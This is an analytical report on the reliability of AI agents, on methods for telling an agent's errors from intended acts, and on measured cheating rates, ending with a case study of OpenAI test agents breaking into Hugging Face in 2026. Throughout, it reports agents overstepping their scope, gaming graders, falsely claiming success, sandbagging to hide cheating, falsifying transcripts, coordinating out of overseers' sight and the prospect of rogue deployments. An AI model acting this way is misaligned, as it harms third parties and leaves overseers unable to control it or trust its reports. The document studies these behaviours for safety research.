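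That result is directly relevant to the harm in question, but it is imprecise. If a model classified 16 of the 32 correctly, the 95% interval for its true accuracy would run from 32% to 68%. The strategies also came from one researcher and concerned one company's systems. However, the test may have been easier than the real task, because an agent working alone would have to think of a strategy as well as recognise a good one.

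80,000 Hours adds two examples of poor judgment outside security. Opus 4.7 received $5,000 and four days of internet access, was told to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in any of four runs. By the bound in the previous section, four failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 53%. In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, a model managing a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days. The shop could reopen, but a hidden deployment that failed as publicly would probably not recover.

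From this mixture METR drew two conclusions. Agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. (The evidence on motive came largely from agents that cheated or exceeded their instructions on hard tasks.)

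The two conclusions differ because the tasks differ. Starting a small deployment takes relatively few steps, most of them ordinary computing work that agents do well. Keeping one going for weeks takes a long series of correct decisions, any of which could expose the agent, and it may not learn that someone has become suspicious until it is too late. Rein thought that any single rogue action inside Anthropic might well go unnoticed, but that an agent would need so many to achieve anything meaningful that the company would catch it within days or, at most, weeks. If each action had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery in 300 actions would be about 95%.

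METR's argument avoids the weakness of the everyday argument because it relies on errors in skills that a robust deployment needs. METR also offered reassurance only about the harm that those errors would prevent. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours video, says until 2026 one could confidently argue that agents were too unreliable for their motives or opportunities to matter much. He thinks that argument no longer holds up well.

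### Limits of METR's assessment, and what followed it

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have left partway through without the public learning of it. Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the removal mattered greatly to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers still have to trust its judgment about what was safe to omit.

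The assessment also describes only the agents of early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring", according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. Errors would offer less protection as agents improved, but better defences would restore some of it by making each error more damaging to a rogue deployment.

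METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but does not appear to have published one by 20 November. It had published two narrower assessments, neither of which replaces a comparison across four companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses one company's account of its own risks, using only that account. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how much AI speeds up research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

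*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provides some newer evidence on judgment from tests of public models. METR staff did not consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the gap between checkable work and judgment still existed in November, at least on these tasks. Neither task measures stealth, though, and an agent needs little stealth if nobody is monitoring it. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they had hacked through other systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

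### Will the reliability gap last?

Arachne Mag argues that agents will probably remain unreliable and that this will limit the harm they can do. So far, reliability has improved more slowly than capability. Extra computation, both in training and when a model answers, helps most in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Much other work has no agreed standard of success, and businesses change, so training for today's version of a job may soon be out of date. Shortages of power and money may also slow the growth of computing. The essay concludes that models that can't replace office workers are "certainly not going to string together thousands, or even millions" of the precise actions needed to take over the world. It also says that nobody can forecast reliability with much confidence.

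The essay's strongest evidence is a set of ten benchmarks on which leading models of mid-2026 did poorly. Two of them lead to different conclusions about retries. On a test of banking customer support, GPT-5.5 averaged a 37% success rate and passed all four attempts on 21% of tasks. If its chance had been 37% on every task, it would have passed all four on only 2%. So it could do some tasks dependably but did poorly on many of the others, and retries would help less on those than you would expect from the average.

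On a test of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 78% and passed all five attempts on 29% of tasks. Since 0.78^5 is also about 29%, either the model was about equally likely to pass every task, or someone calculated the second figure from the average instead of counting. If it was equally likely to pass every task, five attempts would almost always include a correct one. But an accountant who can't check the work wouldn't know which answer was correct, so this unreliability is a serious problem for them. It would be much less of an obstacle to an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked.

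Those who expect the gap to close can cite how quickly agents are improving at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

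How soon such agents would reach 95% depends on how we extrapolate from two data points. On tasks of two to four hours, the failure rate fell from 77% to 54% in seven months. If it keeps falling by the same proportion every seven months, it will take almost four years to reach 5%. But the odds of success (successes divided by failures) nearly tripled over the same period, and if they keep growing at that pace, agents will reach 95% in under two years. We can't tell from these data which projection is better, and both may be wrong.

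In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same kind of company data to argue that progress is slower than benchmarks suggest. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam's figures are compatible with OpenAI's 46% success rate on much longer tasks, because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. His figures are a good reason to distrust benchmark forecasts of dependable work. They are much less informative about when an agent could carry out a break-in, because an attacker who can retry doesn't need an 80% success rate.

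Others think that people can buy reliability by paying for more attempts. A commenter on Arachne Mag's essay pointed out that human programmers are unreliable too, and that software companies cope by having them test and review each other's work. Different models could fill those roles, and their speed could compensate for their lack of skill, though the commenter suspected that this was still too expensive. Some organisations seem willing to pay a great deal. OpenAI reported that, at list prices, its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

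More attempts can make up for unreliability only if someone or something can recognise a good result and the bad ones do no lasting damage. Both conditions often hold when a model is looking for a flaw in a program, but they rarely hold when it is trying to stay hidden, because each further attempt is another chance to be discovered.

That makes long covert operations the sceptics' best case. These operations depend on skills that are hard to check, which training struggles to teach. But the protection may disappear suddenly as agents improve. Consider a covert operation of 200 steps that fails if the agent makes a single mistake. An agent that errs on 2% of steps succeeds 2% of the time. If its error rate halves, it succeeds 13% of the time, after another halving 37%, and after a third 61%. An evaluator who counted only completed operations would see almost none at first, and then a rapid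 rise.

Unreliability can therefore stop protecting against this kind of harm before it disappears. AI companies are working hard to improve their models' strategic planning, and Wiblin says nobody yet knows whether scaling up current methods will be enough or new ones will be needed. METR found that agents could not sustain a robust deployment, but until someone repeats its tests on newer agents, we can confidently apply that finding only to the agents of February and March 2026.

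## Telling a mistake from an intended act

A company asks an agent to free 20 gigabytes on a server and to leave the records alone. The agent reports that it has finished, but an employee notices that a folder called "records" is gone. Success rates can't explain why the agent deleted it. The reason matters because rewriting one line of the instructions would fix a misunderstanding, but an agent that wanted the folder gone might find another way to delete it.

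### One deletion, four explanations

The agent may have misread the instruction, perhaps taking "the records" to mean entries in the customer database. It may have forgotten the constraint because the first message no longer fit within the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. If it had found only 14 gigabytes of useless files, it may have overreached and deleted the folder as the quickest way to reach 20. Or it may have been pursuing another outcome. If the folder held the log of a test the agent had failed, the agent may have wanted to destroy the log and used the disk space as a pretext.

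The deletion looks the same in all four cases. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about computer security in *Position*. One of them reviewed 45 benchmark tasks in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful, such as changing who receives a payment. For every task, the researcher could think of a routine situation in which a legitimate user would want the same action.

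Siu and colleagues also distinguish an agent's objective from its individual actions. An agent that destroys a production database while fixing a storage problem is overreaching, because it still has the objective its user set but has gone beyond what that objective permits. An agent that deletes the database for reasons of its own has changed its objective, even if it types the same command. They add that the agent may have obeyed someone with no authority over it. For example, the folder might have contained a note saying that old records were safe to delete. This is a kind of misreading, because the agent mistook whose instructions applied.

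An evaluator should also check whether the user stated the constraint. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in 100 real exchanges between users and coding agents, 56% of the initial instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Agents could have inferred about half of the useful additions from the project. In one of the paper's examples, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries payments. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

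Eight leading models attempted tasks built this way. Their success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they had the full requirements, mostly because they failed to use the available evidence. Some never opened the file that settled the question. An agent with this weakness can do a lot of damage while trying only to follow its instructions.

### Changing the conditions and running the agent again

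The four explanations predict different results when an evaluator changes one condition and runs the agent on a fresh copy of the server.

| Explanation | What the evaluator changes | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Gives the folder's exact name and location | The agent leaves the folder alone |
| Forgotten constraint | Shortens the job, so that the first message stays within reach | The agent leaves the folder alone |
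| Overreach | Adds 30 gigabytes of obviously useless files | The agent deletes those files instead |
| Another outcome | Adds the useless files, and moves the log elsewhere in half the runs | The agent still deletes the folder, but only when the log is in it |

The evaluator first has to repeat the original task unchanged to learn how often the agent deletes the folder. Suppose it does so in 12 of 20 runs, and in 1 of 20 after the evaluator adds the useless files. If the extra files made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur about once in 2,300 such comparisons. If the agent had instead deleted the folder in 9 of the 20 runs with the extra files, a gap at least as wide as that would occur about half the time by chance, and the experiment would have shown very little.

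Rare acts are harder to study. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion if deletions happen once in 200 runs. Repeating the runs also can't distinguish a consistent misreading from a consistent aim, since both produce the same deletion every time.

The evaluator could also change the incentive by telling the agent that 14 gigabytes will be enough. If the deletions stop, the target probably caused them. But any extra sentence might make the agent more careful in general, so the evaluator needs a comparison group that receives an equally long sentence unrelated to the target.

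Some cases of overreach begin with an obstacle that the evaluator can remove. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from OpenAI in which an agent doing legitimate work got the error "Access is denied", inferred that security controls might be blocking it, and tried to get around them. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a password for using an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the task called for GPT-3.5 and that the scorer checked only the output, then searched online for a free model and used that instead. The evaluator could top up the account and rerun the task. If the agent then used GPT-3.5, the lack of credit had led it to break the rule.

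Using a reminder to test for forgetting is unreliable, because the reminder also puts more pressure on the agent to obey. A better test is to copy the run just before the deletion, ask the copy which folders it must not touch, and let the original continue. If the copy names the records folder and the original deletes it, the constraint was still available to the model. The deletion could still be a lapse, since the models that miscounted letters also failed to use a correct count that was available internally.

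### Stated reasoning and concealment

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a sentence about deleting the records to reach 20 gigabytes would seem to show that the agent deleted them on purpose. METR found that the most advanced models at four companies in early 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks and could not reason at length without it, so a complicated plan would probably leave traces in the text.

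Deleting a folder doesn't take a complicated plan. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR objected that a model might act on a bad goal without putting it into words. Training can encourage this, because a model penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning, but after investigating found that this may not have been true. METR still thought hidden reasoning of this kind was unlikely in Opus 4, and agreed that the overall risk was low.

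Reasoning text can also make an agent look guiltier than it is, because a sinister sentence may have had no effect on what the agent did next. An evaluator can check this by removing the sentence, rerunning the agent from that point many times, and seeing whether the agent's deletions become less frequent.

Concealment is usually better evidence of intent than a stated reason, because it suggests that the agent's behaviour depends on what an overseer might notice. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. In 5, the deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. A misread or forgotten instruction doesn't explain a case described by 80,000 Hours, in which an agent obtained the answer key for its task and deliberately submitted a worse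 answer, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal the cheating.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR says routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the catalogue includes only cases that somebody found, and METR says it can't rule out much worse ones.

Clear evidence of concealment doesn't show an agent's ultimate goal. The agent with the answer key was hiding that it had taken a shortcut on its assigned task. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The known incidents therefore support the overreach explanation much better than the explanation that agents were pursuing another outcome.

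Some apparent concealment is innocent, since agents often delete temporary files and a false report may repeat an honest mistake. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* classifies a false report in a real coding session as incompetence if the agent had some basis for its claim, such as a test summary that it misread, and as fabrication if the transcript contains no basis. In one session, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, and every reply came back empty. The agent then wrote down specific decisions that the user had never made, in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

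The rule is useful because it gives a judge something to look for in the transcript. But fabrication is weaker evidence of intent than it appears. A model that invents a court case also has no basis for it, and may just be producing the kind of text that usually comes next. The rubric doesn't require proof that the agent knew its claim was false.

### Consistent and scattered errors

When no transcript settles the matter, the pattern of errors over many attempts may help. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that serve no goal at all. They divide a model's error into two parts:

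error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error every time and approaches 1 as its errors become completely inconsistent.

Suppose a server has four folders and only "temp" is safe to delete. Three agents make ten attempts each and delete one folder per attempt.

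| | temp (right) | records | photos | backups | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Agent B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Agent C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

These figures come from writing each choice as four numbers, with 1 for the deleted folder and 0 for the others. The right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Agent A's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so its bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. A wrong choice has a squared error of 2. Agent A is wrong six times in ten, so its average squared error is 1.2, and the remaining 0.48 is variance.

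Agents A and B are right equally often but need different remedies. If each made many attempts and used its most common choice, Agent A would end up with "records" and Agent B with "temp".

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model responds to the prospect of being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

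Long reasoning may just be a sign of a hard question, so they also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although both halves were right about equally often. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors were more consistent on easy questions but, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest ones.

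In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

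RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, complained that the paper shifts between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning, and that its experiments could not support conclusions about future AI whatever their results. A commenter added that the share of error due to variance has little to do with whether a system reasons coherently. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by length of reasoning, doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. The comparison between attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, but an attempt may also run long because it has already gone wrong. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

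Bias is also a poor measure of intent. Agent C's errors are as consistent as possible because it deletes "records" every time, but a single ambiguous word in its instructions could produce the same result. Agent B's errors vary, but they could all serve one aim. If all three wrong folders contain logs of tests it has failed, every error destroys evidence. If the evaluator then recorded only whether the agent had deleted a folder containing such a log, Agent B's results would be identical to Agent A's, and variance would account for 40% of its error instead of 60%. The split between bias and variance therefore depends on how the evaluator classifies outcomes, and an evaluator who hasn't thought of the agent's possible aim may choose the wrong classes.

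Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that part of a model's bias can come from a difference between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They believe their tasks involved little of this bias, but worry that it would dominate wherever training rewards the wrong thing. Cheating may be such a case, because a model that cheats undetected in training receives the same reward as one that did the work.

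### Measuring propensity alongside capability

A measure of propensity has to allow for error in both directions. An agent that asks permission before deleting each file may never finish, and one that never asks will sooner or later delete something important. Item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate ability from test answers, assumes that more ability always helps. A method that researchers proposed in 2026 assumes instead that each task has an ideal band for a propensity, and that success becomes unlikely on either side of it. With x for the agent's propensity, L and H for the low and high edges of the band, and b for how sharply success falls, one curve of this shape is

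P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − L))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−b(H − x)))

If the band runs from 2 to 6 and b is 3, an agent at 4 succeeds more than 99% of the time, while an agent at 1 or 7 succeeds about 5% of the time.

The researchers pushed six families of models towards too much or too little of various propensities and measured the shift. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used to make them. Propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. However, language models set the ideal ranges, and a propensity induced deliberately may be steadier than one that appears unprompted.

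Capability alone can be a poor guide to whether an agent stays within its task. Mavali and colleagues rewrote 89 command-line tasks to leave a necessary detail out of the user's request. They put the detail in a file or message that the agent would probably read, next to an unrelated instruction, such as one to create a marker file. A well-behaved agent would use the detail and ignore the instruction. The researchers' "task alignment" score multiplies two rates. One is how often the agent completes the task after seeing the detail, counting only tasks it can do with full instructions. The other is how often it ignores the unrelated instruction after seeing it.

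| Model | Original tasks solved | Used the detail | Ignored the unrelated instruction | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

Mavali and colleagues describe capability and task alignment as only weakly coupled. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages for all ten models they tested, is 0.34. Without Opus 4.7, it is −0.30. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

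A low score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had any aim of its own. Its most common failure was to do an unrelated errand along with the user's task, much as an agent might delete a folder because a note inside it said to. An evaluator can test whether the note caused the deletion by removing the note and running the task again. Filtering out every instruction the agent finds in its surroundings is a poor solution, because the six defences that Mavali and colleagues tried often also suppressed details the agent needed.

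### How often agents cheat

Impossible tasks are useful for measuring propensity because no agent can succeed at them, whatever its ability. The agent must either admit failure or claim a success it didn't have. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI reported in a document published with GPT-5.5 that the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model and 10% for the one before that.

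Cheating rates are even higher on some very hard tasks. 80,000 Hours quotes an extreme case, in which METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs across METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

These percentages have different denominators. If an agent makes 100 attempts, 25 appear to succeed, and 4 of those 25 cheated, then cheating runs make up 16% of the successes but 4% of the attempts. Both percentages may leave out failed attempts to cheat. METR counted more than 100 cheating solutions in its evaluations and thinks there were probably more unsuccessful attempts. METR also couldn't produce a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because it was uncertain how to count cheating.

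Serious misconduct is much rarer in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat. In SWE-chat, an agent severely overstated its success in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened the monitoring or review of its work without permission in 1.9%. At the first rate, a user would more likely than not encounter at least one severe overstatement in 40 sessions.

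Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions. If it gave a severe verdict, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write the best case for the agent's innocence before deciding whether to overturn it. The rubric for overstated success excludes claims that the agent seemed to believe on some basis, but serious consequences alone could make a case severe, so neither rate measures how often agents meant to deceive. The sessions for each model also came from a different, non-random part of the data, so comparisons between models are unreliable.

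According to 80,000 Hours, cheating rates vary so much because cheating becomes common only when tasks are very hard or impossible. A cheating rate therefore means little without knowing how hard the tasks were. In the disk-space example, an agent that never touches the records when there are plenty of useless files might often touch them when there are no useless files.

### Reading intent into anecdotes

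Critics say that researchers have been too quick to find intent in a few striking stories of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users don't share. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) summarise this criticism in *Scheming in the wild*, although they take the risk seriously. According to the critics, some experiments have produced anecdotes instead of testing a hypothesis. Others use prompts that encourage the model to play an evil AI, or show only that it can scheme when pushed, which is evidence of capability rather than propensity.

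The criticism is worth taking seriously because even rare coincidences add up over many runs. If one innocent run in 10,000 looks like a plot, a million innocent runs would produce about 100 such transcripts, twice the number in METR's catalogue.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues responded by looking for evidence outside the laboratory. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and scored reports of suspicious behaviour out of 9. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents that scored 5 or more. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents might explain much of the rest.

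Not all of the 698 incidents are schemes, because the researchers also counted related behaviour, such as acting against a user's wishes without hiding it. Using real cases avoids the problem of artificial set-ups but not the problem of selection, since people tend to post what surprises them. METR's catalogue also avoids artificial set-ups, by leaving out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but it has a similar selection problem because the 18 incidents from METR's own evaluations are the ones METR found most interesting.

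A striking case can still lead to good evidence if someone reruns it under changed conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate their worst incidents in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review the work, and could run the models involved and analyse training data. An outsider with only the transcript can't run such tests, such as checking whether an agent that deleted a log would still delete it if the log were moved to a different folder.

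### Models that recognise a test

Rerunning the agent on a copy of the server helps only if the agent behaves there as it would on the real one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite experiments in which models behaved differently when a prompt contained hints that it was a test. An agent that recognised the copy might leave the records alone in all twenty reruns, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the original deletion was an accident.

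Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it may be being tested. In its review, METR warned that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without writing any reasoning about them, in which case its transcripts would show no sign of this. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on behavioural tests, and METR thought the company had overstated its confidence in ruling this problem out. METR suggested measuring whether a model can tell tests from real use, preferably after training it to do so. If the model fails even after that training, it probably wasn't recognising tests before.

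Records of real work largely avoid the problem, which is one reason *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used them. But an evaluator can't change one condition in a finished session.

A model may fail on purpose, so a claim that it can't do a task also needs evidence that it was trying to succeed. Anthropic argued that pretending to be weak would rarely help a misaligned model, because companies give unreliable models less work and therefore fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, arguing that a model could benefit from hiding its abilities, or from misleading researchers about long-term trends, while it waited for a better chance. Anthropic also expected that training its models to perform reliably would make such pretence very difficult. METR replied that the training might have covered only short tasks, which would leave a model freer to underperform on long ones.

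The agent that spoiled its stolen answer lowered its own score on purpose, but only to hide that it had cheated on a single task. METR was less worried about deception by Opus 4 partly because the model's abilities were limited, and that reason weakens as models improve.

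## A worked case: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The agents made serious mistakes during the intrusion, so the case is a good test of whether errors protect people from dangerous actions.

Two accounts appeared on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own inquiry, and a longer technical report describes it in full.

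### What happened

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 computer-security tasks. Each task gives an agent a program and one specified flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag, which the developers did not intend. By one estimate, this problem affects 30 to 40% of the programs.

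OpenAI restarted these tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help there, and others found it and replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

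On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents broke in the next day, and about 700 of them took part. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion a day later. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

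### The agents' errors

The agents' biggest mistake was about how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of the first message, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted it and received full marks. Instead, agents on the board set out to deceive a stricter scorer that OpenAI was not using.

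The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag through the specified flaw. They expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would find where the flag first appeared. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to stage a legitimate-looking success, learn how the scorer worked, or alter the record of what they had done.

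The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer made its decisions. Wijk and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, including about 60 for which this was the main motive. It labelled roughly 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

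The agents' belief was wrong but reasonable. The published benchmark includes the second check, but OpenAI had built its own version without it. The agents could retry almost every step except submitting their answer, which ends the run, so they had no easy way to discover their mistake. Their efforts did not improve their scores. OpenAI calls the result a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned about how to satisfy their grader but were wrong about what it checked.

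Some of the agents' other beliefs had less support. Some agents thought Hugging Face might host the scorer, or the programs they were supposed to attack, and the investigators could not determine why. In another large project, agents tried to replace those programs with easier ones. They built the replacements but never got them into use, and the investigators think the whole plan may have been unfounded.

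Coordination sometimes broke down too. The agents developed rules for shared work, including messages that asked others to wait or vetoed a plan. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its request to wait. A third agreed to test a way of restarting its own machine and never came back, and the others warned each other not to try it. At other times the rules worked. When the agent responsible for a shared file went silent, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The first agent later returned and thanked it.

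### What the agents could do together

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The clearest example is learning what happens after an agent submits its answer, which a lone agent can't observe because its run has ended. On the board, an agent near the end of its budget could volunteer to submit and leave behind a script that reported to the others. After many failed attempts, one of these scripts revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

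The group also built tools to falsify parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained such changes, though all the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

It is less clear how much the collaboration helped overall. The investigators say they would need more experiments to know how difficult the milestones were. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and some of their coordination may have been a distraction. A few agents also made the discoveries that gave the group access to Hugging Face. One found the credentials and, the next morning, the first way to extract data. Another was the first to run its own code on the company's servers. The incident is therefore strong evidence that these models could break into a real company, but much weaker evidence that doing so took 700 agents.

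An evaluator who tested each agent alone would have missed whatever the group added. ExploitGym scores could also have led an evaluator to underestimate how dangerous the agents' hacking skills were. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this set. Agents that were failing these tasks went on to break into a real company's servers, and many of the tasks were probably impossible.

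### How many attempts it took

We can't calculate a success rate from the incident. The 700 agents shared credentials, methods and results, so they were not making 700 independent attempts. Together they produced one major intrusion, and OpenAI says they also tried various other attacks that failed.

The number of agents still matters, because only one of them had to start a message board. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so (both figures are invented), at least one would start a board about 86% of the time. The others then only had to find it. Of the 533 agents already active on the real board before the attack, over 90% joined the attack.

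Most failures also set the agents back very little. When Hugging Face's systems rejected some of them as bots, they looked for another route. They apparently never managed to create accounts, but they had other people's credentials. An agent that crashed its own machine removed only one of hundreds of agents from the attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and many of those could fail without ending the attack.

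Errors should have offered more protection against a long covert operation. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they broke in, which is consistent with METR's earlier judgment that agents could not sustain a rogue deployment against a determined response. But this was not a clean test, because many agents, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators, had already stopped early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs.

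The defenders also missed opportunities. According to OpenAI, agents had used improvised message boards during training since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using one, but the on-call responders advised them that they did not need to stop the run. The agents' lack of stealth would have hindered them more if someone had acted on what it revealed.

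### What the agents knew and wanted

The agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, so a misread instruction does not explain the attack. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often understood they were doing something unintended. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," using "HF" for Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

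The agents' behaviour also adapted to obstacles and seemed to follow a purpose. One leading coordinator assigned other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in its tasks. When they found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget, but its behaviour suggests that breaking into Hugging Face was a means of influencing the scorer.

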